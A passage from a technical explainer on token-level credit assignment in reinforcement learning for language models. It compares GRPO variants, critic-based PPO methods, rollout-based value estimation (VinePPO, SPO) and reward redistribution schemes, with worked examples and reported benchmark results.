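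Two newer methods in Lambert's comparison, GSPO and CISPO, keep GRPO's group-based advantages but change how they correct for the policy's drift from the version that sampled the responses. GSPO computes one probability ratio for the whole response instead of one per token. CISPO limits the ratio's size without cutting off any token's gradient, so rare but important tokens still contribute to the update. Neither method identifies which tokens earned the reward.

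Even with one advantage per response, developers must decide how length affects the update. The original GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, so a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 pushes each token down by 0.001 if the answer has 1,000 tokens, but by only 0.0001 if it has 10,000. Lambert warns that such length biases can encourage overthinking. A variant called DAPO averages over all tokens in the batch, while another, Dr. GRPO, divides by a fixed maximum length. Both give tokens in long and short responses equal weight.

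### When every response gets the same score

Whole-response training stalls when the responses to a prompt all get the same score. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to a question and a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Using the sample standard deviation, the advantages are:

| Right answers out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of a right answer | – | 2.47 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0 |
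| Advantage of a wrong answer | 0 | −0.35 | −0.94 | −2.47 | – |

If none or all eight of the answers are right, every score equals the group's mean, so every advantage is 0. Programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero. RLOO has the same problem, since its advantages are also all 0 in these cases.

If each answer is right with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is uniform with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$:

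| Success rate | 50% | 20% or 80% | 10% or 90% | 1% or 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 4 | 12.5% | 41% | 66% | 96% |
| Groups of 8 | 0.8% | 17% | 43% | 92% |
| Groups of 16 | 0.003% | 3% | 19% | 85% |

Uniform groups can be more common than a model's average accuracy suggests. A model that always solves half the questions and never solves the other half has an average of 50%, but every group is uniform. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proves that, for a given average, variation in difficulty can only increase the share of uniform groups. In one run with groups of four, 69% of 800 logged groups were uniform.

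Larger groups don't remove the problem. *EP-GRPO* (2026) tracked a run on the MATH dataset with groups of eight and found zero reward variance in 59% of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that the usual loss and accuracy curves can look stable while the updates do nothing. Developers should therefore log the share of uniform groups directly.

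Some of these lost updates don't matter, because the model has little left to learn from questions it always answers correctly. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as a natural curriculum that concentrates learning on questions at the edge of the model's ability. Losing updates from all-wrong groups matters more, since those groups come from the questions the model most needs to learn. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct attempt and a model's relative performance. This doesn't show that the lost updates hurt performance, because a weaker model would fail more problems outright anyway.

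Developers often respond by filtering the questions. Lambert reports that many teams sample around 16 answers to each question before training and keep only the questions that the model solves 20% to 80% of the time. DAPO instead filters during training, discarding groups of answers that all receive the same reward. Both approaches keep the batch informative, but they exclude the hardest questions and use computation on answers that never contribute to an update.

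Larger groups also help, but they require more sampling. In the *Gradient Starvation* experiments, Dr. GRPO reached 28.4% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K with groups of four and 81.7% with groups of eight. Replacing the group mean with a fixed reference point, so that even an all-wrong group produces an update, raised these scores to 73.8% and 85.8%, a much larger gain for groups of four. An update from an all-wrong group can make the failed attempts less likely, but the group contains no successful attempt to reinforce. If the model's chance of success is exactly zero, these updates are only noise and average to zero.

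### Grading the failures

Another remedy is to score wrong answers by how good they are. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, combine a pass/fail check with a reward model in a method called HERO, which Tao and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. Simply blending the two signals tended to destabilise training. HERO instead sorts the responses to a prompt by whether they passed, then uses the reward model's scores to rank responses within each set. Let $u$ be a response's reward-model score after rescaling, so that the lowest score in its set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Its reward is

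$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the response fails the check} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta u & \text{if it passes} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, failed responses score between −0.05 and 0.05 and passing ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so a failed response always scores below a passing one. If four answers all fail and the reward model scores them −2, 0, 1 and 2, their rewards become −0.05, 0, 0.025 and 0.05 instead of all being equal. HERO also multiplies the rewards for each prompt by a weight between 0.5 and 2, which is higher when the reward model's scores are more spread out.

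Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 mathematics problems with easily checked answers. The first two columns below show the results. The third shows the results of training on 2,000 problems whose answers come in forms that are hard to check by rule.

| Reward | Easy training, easy tests | Easy training, hard-to-check tests | Hard-to-check training, easy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
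| Pass/fail check only | 58.3 | 57.1 | 47.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 | 56.8 |

The model had scored 48.2 on the easy tests before reinforcement learning, so training with the check alone on hard-to-check problems made it slightly worse. Part of the difficulty is that the checker misses correct answers. On a separate set of hard-to-check problems, one widely used rule-based checker recognised only 39% of them, so some groups that appear to be all wrong contain right answers. HERO also scored highest on the easy tests with a second model, OctoThinker-8B. It beat the reward model alone by 2.0 points after training on easily checked problems and by 5.6 points after training on hard-to-check ones. GPT models judged the hard-to-check tests, which makes those scores less certain.

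Most of the benefit came from grading the failed responses. In an ablation with Qwen, grading only those responses raised accuracy on the easy tests from 59.4 to 61.4. Using a reward model ten times larger made little difference.

If the training program divides by the group's standard deviation, as original GRPO does, $\alpha$ cancels out whenever every answer in the group fails, so a small value gives no protection. The four failed answers above then get advantages of −1.32, −0.15, 0.44 and 1.02, and the update makes the best-scoring wrong answer more probable, as strongly as it would with a large $\alpha$. The weight for each prompt cancels too. For either setting to matter in such a group, a developer has to drop that division or apply the weight after it.

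Tao and colleagues call the reward model's scores dense because they vary continuously. HERO's reward is still sparse in the sense used here, because it is a finer score for the whole response. If a failed solution sets up the right equation and then makes an arithmetic slip, HERO can rank it above a solution that was wrong from the start, but the equation and the slip still receive the same multiplier.

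## Estimating the value of an unfinished response

A training program can use a single final score to assign credit to each sentence if it can estimate the value of the response before and after that sentence. In the four-sentence example, the second sentence lowers the value from 0.6 to 0.2, so its credit is −0.4. Nobody has to judge the sentences separately, and the reward stays the same.

The value of an unfinished response is hard to estimate. PPO trains a critic to predict it. VinePPO, a variant without a critic, has the policy finish the response several times and averages the scores. Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling, a method from Meta, trains the reward model to predict its own final score from partial text.

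### How the final reward fades in PPO

When $\lambda$ is below 1, GAE gives the final score less weight the further a token is from the end. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the weights are:

| Tokens before the end | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the final score | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.006 | 0.00004 |

If the critic's predictions stay the same, changing the reward from 0 to 1 raises the multiplier of a token 200 places from the end by only 0.00004. About 95% of the total weight falls on the next 60 tokens, so the token's credit is roughly how much the critic's prediction rises over those tokens. A token that sets up a good solution gets credit only if the prediction rises soon afterwards.

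Fading also weakens the critic's training. In a standard PPO implementation, the critic's target at each token is its current prediction plus the GAE advantage, so the target 200 tokens from the end contains the same tiny share of the final score. The critic therefore learns values for early tokens almost entirely from its own later predictions, which may be wrong.

Language tasks are hard for critics. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Segment Policy Optimization* that each prompt is in effect a separate environment, and that a run may sample only about eight responses to it. So the critic has to generalise from other prompts, whose responses can look very different.

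### Repairing the critic for long reasoning

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) used PPO to train Qwen2.5-32B to reason at length on competition mathematics, with a rule-based checker providing the reward. Under the usual PPO settings, accuracy fell as soon as training began, and responses became much shorter. The reward did not depend on length, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages.

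Yuan and colleagues traced the collapse to how the critic was initialised. Developers often initialise the critic from a reward model, whose outputs tend to be low early in a response and rise towards the end. Suppose this makes the critic's prediction wrongly rise by 0.01 per token. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a token far from the end then gets a spurious advantage of 0.20, while the tenth token from the end gets 0.08. Early tokens therefore get more reinforcement than late ones regardless of their content, and they conclude that this made the model favour short responses.

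Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) makes two changes to PPO. Before reinforcement learning starts, it freezes the policy, samples responses and trains the critic to predict their actual final rewards. During reinforcement learning, it uses separate values of $\lambda$ for the critic and the policy. The critic trains with $\lambda = 1$, so the final reward reaches every token's target in full. The policy keeps a lower $\lambda$, which reduces the noise in its updates.

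The table shows accuracy on AIME problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

| Method | AIME accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 1 | 29.4 |

With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 and GRPO scored 38.9. The paper's headline improvement, from 5.6 to 49.0, compares scores measured under two different token limits. VC-PPO's advantage over GRPO was also specific to mathematics. On graduate-level science questions and programming contests, the two methods scored within a point of each other.

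These results seem to conflict with those of Ahmadian and colleagues and of DeepSeek, who found that PPO did better at $\lambda = 1$ than at 0.95. The results probably differ because ordinary PPO uses the same $\lambda$ to compute the policy's advantages and the critic's targets, so lowering it also worsens the targets. Yuan and colleagues lowered it only for the policy, after training the critic on undiminished rewards, and found that relying on the critic helped once it was good enough.

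The amount of critic pretraining also affected the scores. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, runs scored 20.6 with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. The researchers suggest that the longest pretraining caused overfitting.

The same group extended the method in *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). VAPO adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the response's length $l$:

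$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

This gives 0.98 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. VAPO also makes four changes unrelated to estimating values, including extra imitation training on correct responses. It scored 60 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 50 for DAPO and 5 for ordinary PPO. Three repeated runs peaked at 60 to 61.

Removing VAPO's changes one at a time showed that the critic mattered most. The score fell from 60 to 11 without pretraining the critic, to 33 without separate values of $\lambda$, and to 45 without the length adjustment. Removing any of the other four changes left it between 46 and 55. VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO can't be credited to the critic alone, because DAPO also lacks the imitation training. Without that training, VAPO scored 54, a lead of 4 points on a test of only 30 problems.

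VAPO's length adjustment spreads the weight in a token's credit over about 5% of the response, so the final score's weight in the first token's credit is still only about two billionths. Credit for the opening tokens therefore still depends almost entirely on the critic. VAPO works because the critic has learned from full final rewards.

Using a critic doesn't guarantee better results than simpler methods. *VAPO* notes that Open-Reasoner-Zero, an earlier project that used PPO without fading, only matched methods without a critic. Researchers continued to work on critics in 2026, in papers such as *Bringing Value Models Back*, *Le Critique* and *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*.

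### Measuring values by finishing the response

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, replaced the critic with direct measurement. A language model can resume from any point in a response if the program feeds it the text so far. VinePPO uses this ability as follows:

1. The policy writes a response, and the program splits it into steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation.
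2. At each boundary between steps, the policy completes the response $K$ times. The default is nine.
3. A checker gives each completion 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is the estimated value at that boundary.
4. Each step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. Every token in the step gets that advantage.
5. PPO's usual clipped update trains the policy on the original response. The extra completions serve only to estimate values.

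In the four-sentence example, suppose three completions that continue from the end of the first sentence score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and three that continue from the end of the second score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The averages are 0.6 and 0.2, so the second sentence gets the change, −0.4.

In one of the paper's real examples, the model must find $g(4)$ given $f(x) = 2x - 3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5 - 4x$. It should find the $x$ for which $f(x) = 4$. In its second step, the model instead proposes to find $f(x)$ when $x = 4$, and that step gets an advantage of −0.6. The remaining steps get 0 because they follow from a mistake that has already ruined the solution.

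The estimates are right on average for any number of completions, but a single estimate is noisy. When the policy succeeds half the time, the standard error is 0.17 for an average of nine completions and 0.24 for the difference between two such averages. In another example, the estimated value changed by −0.3 and +0.4 over two steps that were neither wrong nor insightful, and changes of that size could easily arise by chance. Such errors average out over many updates. In tests with one, three and nine completions, using more completions gave higher accuracy in less time.

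Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested how well PPO's critic ranks possible next steps. They sampled five from the same point and estimated the true value of each from 256 completions. They then checked whether the critic rated the best step highest. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and for most of training the critic did little better. VinePPO's estimates ranked the best step first far more often.

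The usual diagnostic hadn't revealed this weakness because the critic explained 70 to 90% of the variance in values, which would normally indicate a well-trained network. A critic can reach such figures by telling easy questions from hard ones, even if it can't compare two next steps for the same question. This critic's errors also grew as the reasoning progressed, while VinePPO's shrank towards the end, where the outcome is more settled. The researchers suspect that the critic had memorised typical openings but couldn't generalise to the more varied text that followed.

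VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both grade-school and competition problems, with both models tested, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B. Its lead was larger on the competition problems. VinePPO also reached higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy, so its lead didn't come only from fitting the training questions better.

Fading can't explain PPO's deficit here, because the researchers chose $\lambda = 1$ after tuning, and at that setting the final reward doesn't fade. Each token's multiplier is the final reward minus the critic's prediction, so luck in later steps still affects the credit for earlier ones. VinePPO uses the difference between neighbouring values, which removes most of that luck. The experiment therefore tests the combined effect of more accurate values and more local credit.

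VinePPO saves the 112 GB of memory that a critic and its optimizer need for a 7B model, but it generates much more text. The table shows the average time per training step on competition problems and how much VinePPO saves in reaching PPO's best accuracy.

| Model | PPO step | VinePPO step | Reduction in steps | Reduction in total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 s | 380 s | 9× | 3.0× |
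| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 s | 583 s | 2.8× | 1.5× |

For the smaller model, the average step times imply that total time fell by a factor of only about 1.9, so the reported 3.0× deserves some caution. Responses in these experiments were limited to 1,024 tokens. Reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of tokens has many more boundaries, and each completion from an early boundary takes nearly as much compute as a new response.

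Zhang also cautions that feeding text back into a model may not restore the exact internal state from which it originally continued, which can add noise to the credit. Zhang recommends repeating nominally identical branches to measure that noise.

Extra completions can provide a training signal for some questions on which a whole GRPO group fails. If one failed response has a promising first half, some completions from that point may succeed, and the later step that lowered the chance of success is then penalized. If every completion fails, VinePPO still gets no training signal from the response.

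### Using fewer measuring points

MATH solutions average about eight steps, so VinePPO needs roughly 37,000 extra completions for each batch of 512 responses. Segment Policy Optimization (SPO), by Guo and colleagues, reduces this number by estimating values at fewer points. SPO can place segment boundaries anywhere, including in the middle of a sentence.

For short responses, SPO starts a new segment after every five tokens to which the policy gave a probability below 0.9. The response could plausibly have gone another way at these tokens, so its value is more likely to change there. SPO estimates values at the segment boundaries from nine completions, then uses each segment's advantage to update the policy only on the low-probability tokens.

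Guo and colleagues tested this on grade-school problems with RhoMath 1.1B:

| Method | All tokens | Uncertain tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| SPO | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Restricting GRPO's update to uncertain tokens gained 7.9 points without generating any extra completions. Adding SPO's value estimates then gained only another 3.1 points. The restriction is worth trying before rollouts because it adds almost no computation.

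Estimating the value after every two uncertain tokens worked only slightly better than after every five, while estimating it after every hundred worked much worse. On competition problems with DeepSeekMath 7B, SPO performed about as well as VinePPO while estimating the value at far fewer points.

For long responses, SPO samples a tree. The policy writes six openings of 600 tokens, continues each in six ways for another 600 tokens, and finishes each of those in six ways. This gives 216 complete responses to one question. The value of a segment is the average score of all the responses that contain it, and its advantage is that value minus the average value of its siblings. Unlike VinePPO, SPO also trains on the sampled branches. If every response is 2,000 tokens long, the tree takes about 198,000 tokens to generate, compared with 432,000 for 216 separate responses.

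The researchers trained a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with a limit of 2,000 tokens and then 4,000. They tested it on 500 competition problems under three limits:

| Token limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

SPO's large lead almost disappears when the token limit is high enough for the model to finish its responses. The training mainly taught the model to reach answers in fewer tokens, which is useful when responses must be short, but the trained model solved few additional problems. DeepScaleR, a version of the same model that other researchers trained with GRPO on more data and with limits of up to 24,000 tokens, reached 87.8% at the longest limit tested. SPO updates only uncertain tokens, while the GRPO runs in the table updated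 every token, so part of SPO's lead may come from this difference.

### Training the reward model to score partial text

VinePPO and SPO require more sampling for each new estimate. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) instead trains the reward model so that its output at every token, not just the last, estimates the final score.

Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM) keeps the usual Bradley-Terry loss and adds two terms for each response. Write $r_k$ for the model's output after token $k$ and $r_T$ for its final score:

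$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{k<T}\big(r_k - \text{sg}[r_T]\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k<T}\big(r_k - \text{sg}[r_{k+1}]\big)^2$$

The lookahead term pulls each output towards the final score, and the smoothness term pulls it towards the next output. The symbol $\text{sg}$, for stop-gradient, means that training treats the target as a fixed number. Without it, training would also pull the final score towards the earlier outputs, which are based on less of the response. Nikulkov gave the lookahead term a weight of 0.01 and the smoothness term 0.1.

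Both terms have the expected final score as their minimizer. Suppose half the responses that begin with a certain text end up scoring 2 and the other half 0. The model has to give that opening one number, and the number with the smallest average squared error is the mean, 1. In general, if $Z$ is the final score, $s$ the text so far and $f$ the prediction,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-f)^2 \mid s\big] = \text{Var}(Z \mid s) + \big(\mathbb{E}[Z \mid s] - f\big)^2$$

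Only the second part depends on $f$, and it is zero when $f$ equals the expected score. For the smoothness term, we work backwards from the end. The best output just before the last token is the expected final score. The best output one token earlier is the expected value of that expectation, which is the expected final score given the shorter text. The lookahead term has the same form as the loss for training a critic with $\lambda = 1$, and the smoothness term has the same form as the loss with $\lambda = 0$.

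Nikulkov tested the result by giving reward models only the first half of each of two responses and checking whether they scored the half from the preferred response higher. The table also shows the models' accuracy on full responses.

| Base model | Half, ordinary | Half, TCRM | Full, ordinary | Full, TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 63.5% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 57.6% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
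| Qwen3 4B | 50.4% | 78.1% | 90.3% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1% | 88.7% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |

Five of the seven ordinary models were close to guessing, and the two largest reached only 60% accuracy. TCRM raised accuracy to as much as 88.9%, with almost no change on full responses. In one example, a response listing Fibonacci numbers gives 10 instead of 8. The TCRM score drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers because the later numbers are correct.

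The gains depend on the data. A Llama model that scored 84.6% on half-responses from its own dataset scored 58.0% on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, where its accuracy on full responses was also low. The outputs aren't exact expectations, because their errors correlate with the predictions. They also estimate the outcome if the response continued like those in the training data, whereas PPO needs an estimate of the outcome if the current policy continued it.

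Nikulkov then used TCRM in PPO with Llama 3.1 8B. One version used the same frozen network as both reward model and critic. Another kept the reward model frozen and trained a small add-on, a LoRA adapter, to turn it into a critic.

| Set-up | Peak memory per GPU | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 75.1 GB | 66.4 s |
| TCRM with adapter | 54.9 GB (−27%) | 67.7 s (+2%) |
| Frozen TCRM | 54.8 GB (−27%) | 54.1 s (−19%) |

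For the version with the adapter, Gemini 3 Pro compared the TCRM policy's answers with those from ordinary PPO on 1,000 prompts, judging each pair in both orders. It preferred the TCRM policy's answer in 33.7% of cases and the ordinary policy's in 34.3%. In the rest, it judged the answers tied or its preference changed with the order. The frozen version, which gave the 19% saving in time, wasn't compared this way, but a separate reward model scored its answers similarly to ordinary PPO's.

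The tie suggests that much better predictions halfway through a response don't necessarily lead to better answers. With 1,000 prompts, the 0.6-point gap has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the comparison would probably have detected a large difference but could have missed a small one in either direction.

These runs used $\lambda = 1$, so the tie doesn't show that token-level credit is useless. At that setting the critic supplies only a baseline, so better predictions could reduce noise in the policy update but not change its average. To test TCRM's token-level credit, a developer would have to lower the policy's $\lambda$ or use the changes in the TCRM score as advantages.

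TCRM lets PPO users train without a critic, which takes fewer computing resources and gives answers of about the same quality. RLOO and GRPO users already train without a critic, so they would need evidence that TCRM produces better answers before switching.

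## Spreading the final score over the tokens

A training program can also divide the final score among the response's tokens or sentences as rewards. Researchers call this reward redistribution. It needs no new feedback because the reward model has already produced the score. In the four-sentence example, a final score of 0.3 might become 0.075 for each sentence.

Changing the rewards could teach the policy to do something other than write high-scoring responses. Papers on redistribution usually address this risk with a theorem from 1999.

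### Extra rewards that cancel out

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that developers can add a certain kind of extra reward without changing which policy is best. The developer chooses a function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, and adds this amount to each reward:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

This is potential-based shaping. For text, the potential can depend on the prompt and the tokens so far, and it must be zero once the response is finished. With $\gamma = 1$, the extra rewards over a whole response add up to

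$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1) = -\Phi(s_1)$$

The intermediate potentials cancel, as the values did in the sum of advantages, leaving a term that depends only on the prompt. Every response to that prompt loses the same amount of reward, so the best policy does not change.

The same cancellation works from any token onwards. If $G_t$ is the original return from token $t$, the shaped return is

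$$G'_t = G_t - \Phi(s_t)$$

The potential depends only on the text before token $t$, so subtracting it is the same as subtracting a baseline. When an algorithm uses full undiscounted returns, shaping leaves the average update unchanged. It reduces noise if the potential is close to the true value and can add noise if it isn't, but it adds no information about what people prefer.

In the four-sentence example, a perfect potential gives the sentences rewards of +0.1, −0.4, +0.1 and 0, which are their true contributions. But the returns, summed from each sentence onwards, are −0.2, −0.3, +0.1 and 0. The first sentence helped, but its return is negative because it includes the second sentence's −0.4.

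A critic can cancel the effect completely. When trained on shaped rewards, it learns to predict $V(s_t) - \Phi(s_t)$, and the potential drops out of the advantage. *RED* (Li, Li et al., 2024) proves that the true advantages are the same with and without shaping. But real critics make errors, and PPO relies on their predictions when $\lambda$ is below 1. A critic that starts at zero and trains on shaped rewards gives the same advantages as one that starts at $\Phi$ and trains on the original rewards. A good potential therefore gives the critic a better starting point, but a critic given a bad one must first learn to correct for it.

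### Five ways to split one score

Return redistribution began with *RUDDER* (2019), in which Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues studied tasks with long-delayed rewards. They trained a network to predict the final return from the sequence so far and rewarded each action with the change in the prediction. In the ideal case, the expected future reward is zero at every step, so the learner doesn't have to assign credit for later rewards to earlier actions. They also proved that redistributing the return over the steps of a task, without changing the total, doesn't change which policies are best.

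Language-model developers already have a reward model that predicts scores, so most later methods derive the shares from it. The table applies five methods to the example, assuming that the second sentence states something false and the third partly corrects it.

| Sentence | 1 | 2 (false) | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True contribution | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Even split | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
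| Attention weights | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Prefix scores, ideal model | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.6 | −0.35 | 0.05 | 0 |
| DPO-trained model, ideal case | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.1 | 0 |

The even split rewards the false sentence as much as the others.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces Attention-Based Credit (ABC). A language model computes attention weights, which set how much it draws on each earlier token. ABC takes the weights from the reward model's last layer when the model produces the score, averages them over that layer's parallel attention heads and rescales them to sum to 1 over the response. Each token's reward is its weight times the final score. The row above assumes weights of 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. The false sentence gets the most reward because the reward model attended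 to it most. Attention weights can't be negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the final score, which Chan and colleagues list as a limitation.

RED (short for "reward redistribution") runs the reward model's scoring layer at every token and rewards each token with the change in the score:

$$\tilde{r}_t = r_\phi(x, y_{\le t}) - r_\phi(x, y_{<t})$$

These rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. A single pass through the reward model produces all of them, so RED adds almost no computation.

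The Shapley value, from game theory, is a rule for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, treat the $N$ pieces of a response as the players. If $v(S)$ is the score of a version that contains only the pieces in $S$, piece $i$ receives

$$\sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This is the average change in the score when piece $i$ is added, taken over every order of adding the pieces. Suppose the first sentence always adds 0.6, the false second sentence lowers the score by 0.4, and the third, which corrects the second, adds 0.1 only if the second is present. The Shapley rule splits that 0.1 equally between the false sentence and its correction, which gives the values in the table. The first sentence gets 0.6 instead of 0.1 because SCAR sets the value of an empty response to zero rather than 0.5,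 the expected score given the prompt alone.

The last method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), reads token rewards from a second model trained on the same preferences with DPO.

### What happened when ABC trained models

Chan and colleagues used PPO to train GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to summarise Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model to give helpful answers in dialogue. For each task, they kept the total reward and PPO's settings the same and changed only how the reward was distributed across the tokens. The table shows average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

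| Task | Sparse reward | Even split | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

On movie reviews, ABC reached sparse training's best reward in fewer than half as many steps. It also earned more reward at almost every distance from the reference model, so its advantage didn't come simply from drifting further. On summaries, the three methods' results were too close to tell apart. In dialogue, the even split gained 0.66 points to ABC's 0.77, without any information about which tokens mattered.

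A language-model judge, AlpacaEval 2.0, chose the ABC dialogue model's answers over the sparse model's in 69.3% of comparisons, with a margin of 1.6 points. Chan and colleagues don't report the same comparison for the even split, so the result may not be due to attention.

They also varied the length of the movie reviews, forcing them to be 20–30, 40–60, 90–110 or 140–160 tokens long. As the reviews got longer, more of the sparse runs found a good policy and then diverged from it. The sparse runs that didn't diverge did about as well as the sparse runs with short reviews. All the dense methods, including the even split, stayed stable at every length.

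The fading described in the previous section could produce this pattern. Chan and colleagues don't list their value of $\lambda$, but the default in the software library they used, TRL, is 0.95. At that setting, with a critic whose predictions stay constant, raising the final score by 1 raises the first token's multiplier by these amounts:

| Length of review | Sparse reward | Even split |
|---|---|---|
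| 25 tokens | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 150 tokens | 0.0005 | 0.13 |

Spreading the score lets some of it reach the early tokens, even if the shares are arbitrary. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 would do the same without redistribution, but the experiment didn't test this. Chan and colleagues say they didn't search widely for settings that might have stabilized the sparse-reward runs.

### Shares that depend on text not yet written

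Chan and colleagues argue that ABC can't change which policy is best because it is a form of potential-based shaping. If $\alpha_k$ is the attention weight on token $k$ and $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the final score, their potential after $t$ tokens is

$$\Phi = r_\phi(x,y)\sum_{k \le t}\alpha_k$$

The theorem requires the potential to depend only on the text so far, but both the score and the attention weights here come from the finished response. An opening that the policy could continue in two ways would therefore have two potentials. The definition would work for a fixed policy that always chose its most probable token, because each opening would then have only one continuation, but PPO samples its tokens and changes the policy throughout training.

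The conclusion still holds, for a simpler reason. When the shares of every response add up to its original score, every policy keeps the same expected total, so the best policy doesn't change. Cao and colleagues use this argument for SCAR. It also applies to ABC when the shares replace the terminal reward entirely, a case that Chan and colleagues say their proof doesn't cover. That setting gave the highest reward when they varied the mix of shares and terminal reward on movie reviews.

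But training may not move towards the best policy, even when that policy stays the same. The return for a token leaves out the rewards on earlier tokens, normally because the choice of that token can't change them. With ABC, the even split and SCAR, it does change them, because it affects the final score, from which these methods calculate every share.

Suppose the policy can write the fourth sentence in two ways. The first leaves the final score at 0.3 and receives 30% of the reward model's attention, so the return from that sentence is 0.09. The second lowers the score to 0.2 but receives 60% of the attention, so the return is 0.12. An update based on these returns favours the second version, even though its final score is lower.

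An even split can create a bias towards length. Suppose two responses both have a final score of 1, but one ends at token 100 and the other at token 200. From token 100 onwards, the remaining reward is 0.01 for the short response and 0.505 for the long one, so stopping looks worse than continuing. If the scores are negative, the bias favours stopping early.

The third sentence raises the final score by 0.1, but SCAR assigns half of that gain to the false sentence before it, so the return from the third sentence includes only half of its benefit.

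Using the full total for every token would remove these biases, but it would also remove the effect of redistribution, since each token would again get the same multiplier. The biases don't mean that ABC or SCAR must do worse than sparse PPO, because PPO with $\lambda$ below 1 is already biased wherever its critic is wrong. Sending the score to early tokens may help more than the distorted returns hurt. Neither invariance argument can establish whether it does, so we need experiments to find out.

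### Scoring prefixes or removing pieces

RED avoids this problem because its potential, the reward model's score for the unfinished text, depends only on the tokens so far and therefore satisfies the shaping theorem exactly. However, those scores can be unreliable, since the accuracy of ordinary reward models is often close to chance halfway through a response. In the Reddit summary that Huang and colleagues printed, RED would give the tokens after the first, up to the word "for", a total reward of −2.17 and the remaining tokens a total of 7.69, even though the reward model was not trained to produce the intermediate scores. Such errors only add noise with full returns, but with a lower $\lambda$ they affect the advantages until the critic learns to offset them.

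Li and colleagues nevertheless report gains with PPO. The table shows average reward-model scores on test prompts.

| Task and base model | Before RL | Sparse PPO | ABC | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA 7B | −1.85 | 1.46 | −0.43 | 3.48 |
| Questions, Llama 3 8B | 2.51 | 3.97 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Summaries, LLaMA 7B | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
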